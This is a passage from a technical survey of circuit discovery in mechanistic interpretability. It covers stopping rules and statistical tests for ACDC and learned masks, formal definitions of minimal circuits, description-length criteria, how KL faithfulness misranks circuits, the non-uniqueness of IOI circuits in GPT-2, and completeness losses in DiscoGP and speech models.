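Shi and colleagues suggest that their minimality test offers a principled way to set ACDC's threshold, τ. A researcher would measure the effects of adding random connections and set τ to a high percentile of those effects. The test could also help decide when to stop training a learned mask. A researcher could round the mask at each checkpoint and train until the test finds no unnecessary connections.

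This would take the threshold from the model itself, which is attractive, but the docstring circuit shows how it can go wrong. The random connections in that small model have practically zero effect, so almost any effect counts as significant. Shi and colleagues could still remove a few of the circuit's connections without affecting faithfulness. In such a model, a rule based on significance would stop while the circuit still contained connections that make no practical difference.

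The minimality test only favors smaller circuits, so a second rule is needed to detect when a circuit has become too small. The equivalence test is too strict for this, since every circuit from a trained model failed it. Its result also depends heavily on the number of prompts. A circuit that beats the model on 25% of prompts passes with 20 prompts (p = 0.13) but fails with 100 (p ≈ 0.001). Passing means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real one.

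The sufficiency test has the opposite problem for learned masks. Beating random circuits is informative when someone found the circuit by reasoning about the model, but training a mask is itself a search for a circuit that beats the others. The masks that Cao and colleagues trained on a randomised BERT and the circuit Drori found for a nonsense task would probably pass easily. It would be fairer to compare a learned mask with masks trained the same way on a randomised network or a nonsense task.

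Running any of these tests repeatedly during training also makes a false rejection more likely. Edge Pruning evaluates its mask about 46 times in a run. If each evaluation used fresh prompts and had a 5% chance of a false rejection, the chance of at least one would be about 90%. Shi and colleagues correct for testing many connections but not for testing at many checkpoints.

The consequences depend on which result ends the run:

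- If training stops shrinking the circuit once equivalence is rejected, false rejections stop it too early, and the circuit is too large. Dividing the 0.05 by the number of checkpoints fixes this, at the cost of missing more real differences.
- If training stops once the minimality test finds nothing to remove, a single missed connection can end the run. Dividing the 0.05 further makes this *worse*, because each unnecessary connection becomes harder to detect.

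Waiting for the same result at several checkpoints in a row would help in both cases. Stopping by some other rule and testing the finished circuit once, on prompts not used in training or selection, would be simpler still. New prompts are easy to generate for tasks built from templates. Shi and colleagues warn that researchers could misuse their tests by p-hacking, which means trying variations until one gives the desired result. Testing every checkpoint would make this easy to do by accident.

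The tests also require arbitrary settings. The tolerance of 0.1, the 90% requirement and the size of the random circuits all affect the outcome, though these settings are easier to interpret than a λ.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

"Minimal" can mean several things, and most stopping rules guarantee only the weakest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, all relative to some stated requirement for counting a circuit as faithful:

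- **Quasi-minimal:** the circuit is faithful, and it has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single component makes it unfaithful.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of components makes it unfaithful.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer components.

Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute

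$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0$$

where ⊕ (exclusive or) gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The network combines all six with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂, and a circuit counts as faithful if it also always outputs x₂.

The three-component circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal. Without v₁, the other two cancel and the output is always 0. Removing only v₂ or only v₃ changes the output to x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong whenever x₁ is 1. Removing both leaves v₁, which is correct by itself, so a researcher who tested one component at a time would wrongly conclude that all three were needed.

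The circuit {v₂, v₄} works because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and it is subset-minimal because neither component works alone. It isn't the smallest circuit, since {v₁} works with only one component. The full network is only quasi-minimal, because removing v₁ breaks it but removing v₆ changes nothing.

When Gao and colleagues bisect for the number of nodes that meets a target loss, they get a quasi-minimal circuit, because it misses that target without its lowest-ranked node. Shi and colleagues' minimality test is a statistical check of local minimality. Senthil Kumar's exhaustive search checked small circuits for subset-minimality, and some of the circuits failed.

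### When a simple search is enough

Hadad and colleagues prove that a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit, using a number of checks that grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. They also prove that going through the components repeatedly until none can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the model's size. A single pass, like ACDC's, generally gives a weaker guarantee than local minimality.

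If the faithfulness requirement is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a single pass always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose that a group of components could still be removed from the final circuit without making it unfaithful, and let i be one of them. The search kept i because the circuit at that time was unfaithful without it. But that circuit without i contained every component of the smaller, supposedly faithful circuit, so by monotonicity it must have been faithful too, which is a contradiction.

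An ordinary limit on KL isn't monotonic, because some components push the model towards the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues saw a sign of this on IOI, where faithfulness went up and down as they removed more connections. In the six-component example, {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} isn't.

Hadad and colleagues identify a stricter requirement that is monotonic. The circuit must match the model for every input in a region, whatever values the removed components take within the range they can reach over that region or a larger one. Restoring a removed component cannot break the match, because it only gives the component a value that the requirement already covers. This reasoning also assumes that any mixture of reachable values is itself reachable, which is a strong condition because components in a real network influence one another.

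### What has been proved, and at what cost

Sampling can't prove that a circuit meets such a requirement, because the requirement covers infinitely many inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead join the circuit and the full network into one larger network and run α,β-CROWN on it, a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs over a region of inputs. If the bound on the difference between the two outputs is small enough, the circuit passes.

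They tested this on image networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet). The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others. The search was a single greedy pass, with no learned mask. For each dataset they found 100 circuits by checking sampled inputs and another 100 by proving that the circuit stayed close to the model for all small changes to the images:

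| | Sampled: size, time | Share that hold across the region | Proved: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5, 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2, 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6, 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8, 10 min |
| GTSRB | 28.9, 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6, 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8, 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8, 3 min |

Most circuits that looked faithful on the sampled images stopped being faithful somewhere close by. The proved circuits stay faithful throughout the region in every case, and on average they are at most about a quarter larger than the sampled ones. However, finding a proved circuit for CIFAR-10 took nearly 13,000 times as long as finding a sampled one.

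A second experiment varied the values of the removed components instead of the images. Depending on the dataset, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation held over the whole range of values. The proved circuits again held every time and were about the same size. On MNIST they were smaller, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zero ablation. Each proved CIFAR-10 circuit took about 90 minutes to compute.

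Hadad and colleagues also calculated lower bounds on the size of a faithful circuit. They looked for groups of up to three components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. If the faithfulness requirement is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each group. The smallest set that includes a component from every group is therefore no larger than the smallest faithful circuit. In some runs, the greedy search found a circuit of exactly this size, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists. No other criterion covered so far can prove this when the circuit is too large for an exhaustive search.

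The proofs cover small regions around particular images in small networks, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models. Proving anything comparable about IOI in GPT-2 seems out of reach for now. But local minimality can be checked without a verifier. Someone with a rounded mask of 50 components can try removing each one, check whether the KL on held-out prompts stays within the limit, and repeat until every removal exceeds it, which takes at most 1,275 checks. As a final step for a learned mask, this would take little compute and would also remove components left over from a run that stopped too early.

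### Description length

The minimum description length principle offers another way to choose, by treating the best explanation as the one that compresses the data most. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), which applies it to training whole networks, minimises

$$|H| + |D{:}H|$$

where |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the network and |D:H| is the number needed to describe the data using the network's predictions. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that both terms are in bits, so the criterion doesn't require a tunable trade-off coefficient. For circuits, that would mean no λ.

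Nobody seems to have published a description-length criterion for circuit masks. The closest work is *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which splits a network's weights into components and minimises the description length of those used on each input. The paper compares this method to learning many masks over the weights at once, but doesn't give a rule for choosing among finished masks.

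A simple version for circuits is easy to write down, and trying it shows why it wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose the description of a circuit is a list of its k components, and naming one of n components takes log₂n bits. The data are the full model's answers on N prompts, and encoding them with the circuit's probabilities takes KL/ln 2 extra bits per prompt. The total to minimise is then

$$k\log_2 n + \frac{N\cdot\mathrm{KL}}{\ln 2}$$

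On the six checkpoints of the invented run, this selects the mask with 30 components if N is 1,000, 80 if N is 10,000, and 400 if N is 100,000. The number of prompts now plays the role of the coefficient, and the researcher can choose it freely. The Akaike and Bayesian criteria had the same problem.

The result also depends on the code. A more efficient code would specify the number of components in the circuit, then which subset of that size it is. Only one subset contains all 1,000 components, so describing the full model takes only the 10 or so bits that specify its size. Its KL is zero, so it beats every circuit in the run for any number of prompts. To avoid this, a criterion would have to count the bits needed to describe each component's contents, such as its weights, and the number of bits per weight would then have the same role as λ.

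## What a criterion based on outputs cannot detect

Choosing the mask with the lowest KL at a given size assumes that a lower KL means a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 14 tasks with reference circuits. Four of the tasks (IOI, greater-than, docstring completion, and predicting the letters of an acronym) use pretrained models and circuits that earlier researchers worked out. The other ten come from InterpBench, a benchmark of small models with known circuits.

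### When the worse circuit has the lower KL

They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned edge mask called Edge-SP with 30 seeds per task and 100 prompts per seed. All 1,680 resulting circuits have exactly the size of their task's reference circuit. Geng and colleagues then scored each circuit in two ways:

- **Faithfulness** is the KL from the full model on 100 validation prompts.
- **Held-out agreement** is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's, when removed connections take their values from different prompts. (On greater-than, any valid year counts as a match.)

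The "worse" of two circuits is the one with lower held-out agreement, whether or not it resembles the reference circuit. Faithfulness misranks a pair if the worse circuit has the lower KL. The table shows how often this happens on the four pretrained-model tasks for pairs from the same method, with the average loss of agreement in percentage points in brackets. Each column uses a different ablation to compute the KL.

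| | Values from other prompts | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

On the InterpBench models, the rates in the first column would be between 2.5% and 16.2%, with the learned mask worst. Other scores have similar rates. On the pretrained models, the difference in logits misranks 16.4% of pairs, the difference in probabilities 17.6%, and KL 18.0%.

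Many of the reversals in the first column are probably noise. The rates include reversals with any gap in agreement, however small, and the average gap is two points or less. If two circuits each agree with the full model on about 98% of 100 prompts, the difference between their agreement rates has a standard error of up to 2 points.

The zero-ablation results are harder to dismiss, especially for the learned masks, where relying on KL lowers agreement by almost 12 points on average. But these results compare KL under one ablation with agreement under another, so part of the gap comes from the known disagreement between ablations.

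The clearest failures came from a second experiment, which used no search method. Geng and colleagues replaced some of each reference circuit's edges with random ones, keeping the size fixed. In one InterpBench model, replacing three quarters of the 111 edges lowered average agreement from 99.9% to 10.8%. All 30 of these altered circuits had a lower KL than the correct circuit under zero ablation, but none did under the other two ablations. Presumably, zero ablation made the correct circuit assign high probability to wrong outputs, while the altered circuits spread probability more evenly. Computing the KL under a second ablation before choosing a mask would have exposed the problem.

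Geng and colleagues attribute these misrankings to "context distortion", in which replacing signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's signals on random selections of the removed connections, trying up to 50 selections per pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both validation and test prompts. This shows that which circuit ranks higher can depend on the signals outside the circuits. With 50 attempts, though, some close pairs might flip by chance, so it would help to know how often the same search reverses a correct ranking.

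Held-out agreement is itself a comparison of outputs. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. A score that never misranked a pair could therefore still select a circuit with the wrong mechanism.

### Different circuits with the same accuracy

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* shows how many circuits an output-based rule can accept. It calls a circuit C ε-faithful to a model M on a task if

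$$\mathrm{accuracy}(C) \ge \mathrm{accuracy}(M) - \varepsilon$$

where ε is the largest acceptable drop. To look for alternatives, the researchers first trained an edge mask with DiscoGP under zero ablation, which gave a set of edges R. They then trained another mask with an extra penalty for reusing those edges:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\mathrm{sigmoid}(l_e)$$

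Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, l_e is the trainable number for edge e, and the sigmoid gives the probability that the mask keeps that edge.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both with 100% accuracy. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On the other benchmarks, which cover grammatical agreement and docstrings, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%. Changing only the random seed, without the penalty, gave overlaps of 18.5% to 26.4%.

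Alternative circuits aren't always equally good. On a task of choosing between words such as "herself" and "themselves", one circuit scored 98.0% and the other 91.3%, so a strict tolerance might exclude the second.

The circuits also use many of the same components, with node overlaps of 49% to 93%. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because each circuit contains more than half of the model's components. The two IOI circuits have a node overlap of 64%, compared with about 54% expected for random sets of the same sizes.

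A KL objective gives more reproducible circuits than a task loss and seems to leave fewer alternatives. With Edge Pruning on IOI, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34% after training on KL and by 6% on task loss. On docstrings, the figures were 34% and 11%. The researchers suggest that KL retains edges that preserve the overall output distribution but aren't specific to the task. KL may also exclude circuits that reach the right answers by a different route.

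The paper also gives a proof that alternative circuits must exist, but the proof establishes less than the experiments do. It treats a circuit's effect on the output as the sum of its edges' separate effects, and divides the possible effects into small bins. If there are more circuits than bins, two different circuits must share a bin and therefore have nearly the same output. GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁹³⁷ possible circuits of 1,000 edges, so it is plausible that circuits outnumber bins for a small set of prompts. But if the effect on each prompt is a single number whose range is divided into 1,000 steps, the bins outnumber the circuits after about 650 prompts, and the proof no longer guarantees that two circuits share one. Sharing a bin also shows only that two circuits are close to each other, because the theorem assumes that they are close to the full model and does not prove it.

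Several masks can meet the same output criterion, so a search that stops at the first acceptable one may choose between them based on arbitrary details. For ACDC, changing only the order of the heads within each layer produced IOI circuits that averaged 353 edges but had only 174 in common. The random seed has a similar effect on a learned mask. Training for more steps may not reveal the alternatives, because nothing pushes a mask that already meets the requirement toward a different one. A second run with the overlap penalty searches for them directly.

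### Three edges that solve IOI

The researchers trained 20 IOI circuits in this way and found only 11 edges that appear in all 20, which they interpret as evidence against a common core. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no edges, so 11 is surprisingly many. The 11 edges alone also achieve over 90% accuracy.

Three of them are enough for 86.7%. They form a single path from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of attention head 10.7, and then to the output. Since the head's query and key inputs receive no information about the prompt, it must attend equally to every word.

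Wang and colleagues classified head 10.7 as a negative name mover. In the full model, it attends to the correct name and lowers its score. In the three-edge circuit, it probably lowers the score of every name in the prompt, and lowers the repeated name's score more because that name occurs twice. This would leave the correct name with the higher score. The circuit is fairly accurate, but if this explanation is right, it gets the answer from a head that works against that answer in GPT-2.

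The researchers also removed these edges from the full model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is strange for a single path, since removing one edge should already break it, and the result deserves replication.

When the researchers removed all three edges from the IOI circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they instead prohibited the edges during training, DiscoGP found no IOI circuit with accuracy above 80%. It again found sparse, accurate circuits after they split the prompts by the order of the names. The researchers conclude that no single edge is indispensable, but the three together are hard to replace on the mixed task.

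### Requiring the rest of the network to fail

One proposed safeguard is to test what remains after the circuit's removal, as Gao and colleagues did with their reverse test. DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, introduced, includes this test in training. The complement of a mask m is 1 − m, which keeps everything the circuit leaves out. Its output should be no better than a guess:

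$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} = -\sum_i\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\ln p_{1-m}(y_k \mid x_i)$$

where x_i is a prompt and y₁ to y_K are the possible answers. For two answers, the loss per prompt is lowest at 0.69, when the complement gives each a probability of 50%. It rises to 1.20 if the complement gives one of them 90%, whichever one that is. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

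in which the first term rewards the circuit for giving the full model's predicted answer and the last penalises size.

The table gives the accuracy of each circuit and its complement on GPT-2 small, under zero ablation. HISP masks whole heads and MLP layers, and SP masks individual weights.

| | Agreement: circuit / complement | IOI: circuit / complement | Factual questions: circuit / complement |
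|---|---|---|---|
| HISP | 95.7% / 43.9% | 99.2% / 57.8% | 96.1% / 0.6% |
| SP | 96.5% / 39.0% | 98.4% / 50.0% | 98.2% / 0.7% |
| ACDC | 85.2% / 54.6% | 51.6% / 50.6% | 0.1% / 5.0% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 95.5% / 21.0% | 100% / 57.5% | 96.6% / 0.3% |
| DiscoGP, edges and weights | 98.0% / 26.0% | 100% / 49.2% | 98.5% / 0.3% |

On IOI, complements score close to chance with or without the completeness loss. ACDC's complement scores 50.6% even though its circuit also scores at chance, so a failing complement is poor evidence that a method has found the right edges. Zeroing a large part of the network may be enough to make it fail.

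On the agreement task, DiscoGP's complements score well below the 50% expected from guessing between two words. If accuracy is measured as a choice between two words, reversing the edge-only complement's answers would raise its accuracy from 21% to 79%. That complement therefore still carries information about the answer, although its probabilities may be close enough to 50% to keep the loss low.

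A circuit can pass the completeness check without containing every edge that could support the behaviour. The first of the two nearly separate IOI circuits passes because the model scores 46.2% without it. Yet removing it leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, and the second circuit scores 100% alone. Either the 96 removed edges are crucial to the second circuit, or the other remaining edges interfere with it.

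The completeness loss may also favour components that many tasks need. Yu, Niu and colleagues found that DiscoGP's IOI circuit includes every MLP layer and more early attention heads than the circuit of Wang and colleagues, and concluded that earlier work overlooked essential components. But removing early layers can damage almost anything a model does, so it would be worth testing the complement (the model without the circuit) on unrelated tasks too.

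The reported circuit is the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, so completeness influences training but has no direct role in choosing the final circuit. If several checkpoints tie at 100% accuracy on IOI, the complement's accuracy would be a sensible way to choose among them.

### Completeness in speech models

In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) applied DiscoGP with the same completeness term to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. These models turn speech into internal representations, and a small added classifier, called a head, uses them to label the sound. The tasks included recognising vowels, keywords and emotions.

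On vowels, the full Wav2Vec 2.0 with a trained head scored 55.3% on test data, while the circuit scored 85.6% with 3.1% of the weights and 0.6% of the edges. This 30-point improvement makes it doubtful that the circuit shows how the full model recognises vowels. Wei and colleagues note that the masks add trainable parameters and may adapt the model much as fine-tuning does.

Wei and colleagues also trained masks on networks with random weights and a random head. On vowels, the random version of Wav2Vec 2.0 reached 74.3%, far above chance for 15 vowels and above the full pretrained model. They emphasise that circuits from pretrained models usually did better, often by about 10 points. This advantage is good evidence that pretraining contributes something, but the random networks' results suggest that mask training can learn much of the task by itself, as it did on the randomised BERT.

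Wei and colleagues' main results table gives no accuracies for the complements, so it doesn't show how well the completeness term worked. They suggest early stopping for the edge search because pruning edges after weights sometimes reduced accuracy. On consonants in HuBERT, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 79.4%. But both scores are above the full model's 78.2%, so stopping at the highest accuracy would select the circuit whose accuracy is further from the full model's.

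### Checks during training and afterwards

*MechRL* (2026) tests ground-truth recovery, necessity and specificity against random subgraphs of equal size. Matching the size matters because removing a thousand edges is likely to do some damage wherever they are.

These and the other checks differ in when a researcher can use them:

| Check | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Complement at chance | yes, as a loss | yes |
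| Low overlap with an earlier circuit | yes, once that circuit exists | yes |
| KL under a second ablation | yes, at checkpoints | yes |
| Comparison with random subgraphs | at checkpoints, but not as a direct loss | yes |
| Masks trained on a random network | no | yes, as separate runs |
| Recovery of a known circuit | only in models that have one | only in models that have one |

The completeness loss needs another forward pass at every step, which considerably increases the compute needed for training. A check also becomes less informative once training optimises for it. If the loss rewards a failing complement, the complement's failure partly shows that the optimiser worked. Researchers should therefore keep at least one check out of both training and checkpoint selection.

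Recovering a known circuit can help calibrate a method beforehand, but success may not carry over to other tasks. Geng and colleagues ran Edge-SP with a penalty strength of 1 and at most 300 updates. Its circuits averaged at least 93.8% agreement on every InterpBench task, but only 85.6% on IOI and 33.1% on acronyms, where the reference circuits scored 99.0% and 87.7%. Too few updates may be partly responsible, since Edge Pruning uses ten times as many steps on GPT-2, and the InterpBench scores would not have revealed this problem.

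### What a non-unique circuit can still predict

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that circuit discovery still has a purpose despite the paper's results, because the circuits remain meaningful and causally relevant, and each is one of many valid ways of performing the task.

This is a reasonable defence if the aim is prediction. A small circuit that reproduces the model's answers on new prompts is useful even if another circuit does so equally well. Researchers can also use it to predict mistakes the model might make and test those predictions on the full model, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists and unmatched brackets.

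Two circuits that both meet the criterion can still differ in ways that matter to a researcher who wants to change the model or predict its behaviour on a new kind of prompt. Removing one circuit's edges may have a different effect from removing the other's, and circuits that agree on the training prompts can follow different rules elsewhere, as Drori found with pronouns. Finding both circuits makes it easier to tell which one is wrong, because the researcher can look for prompts on which they give different answers and check which answer the full model gives.
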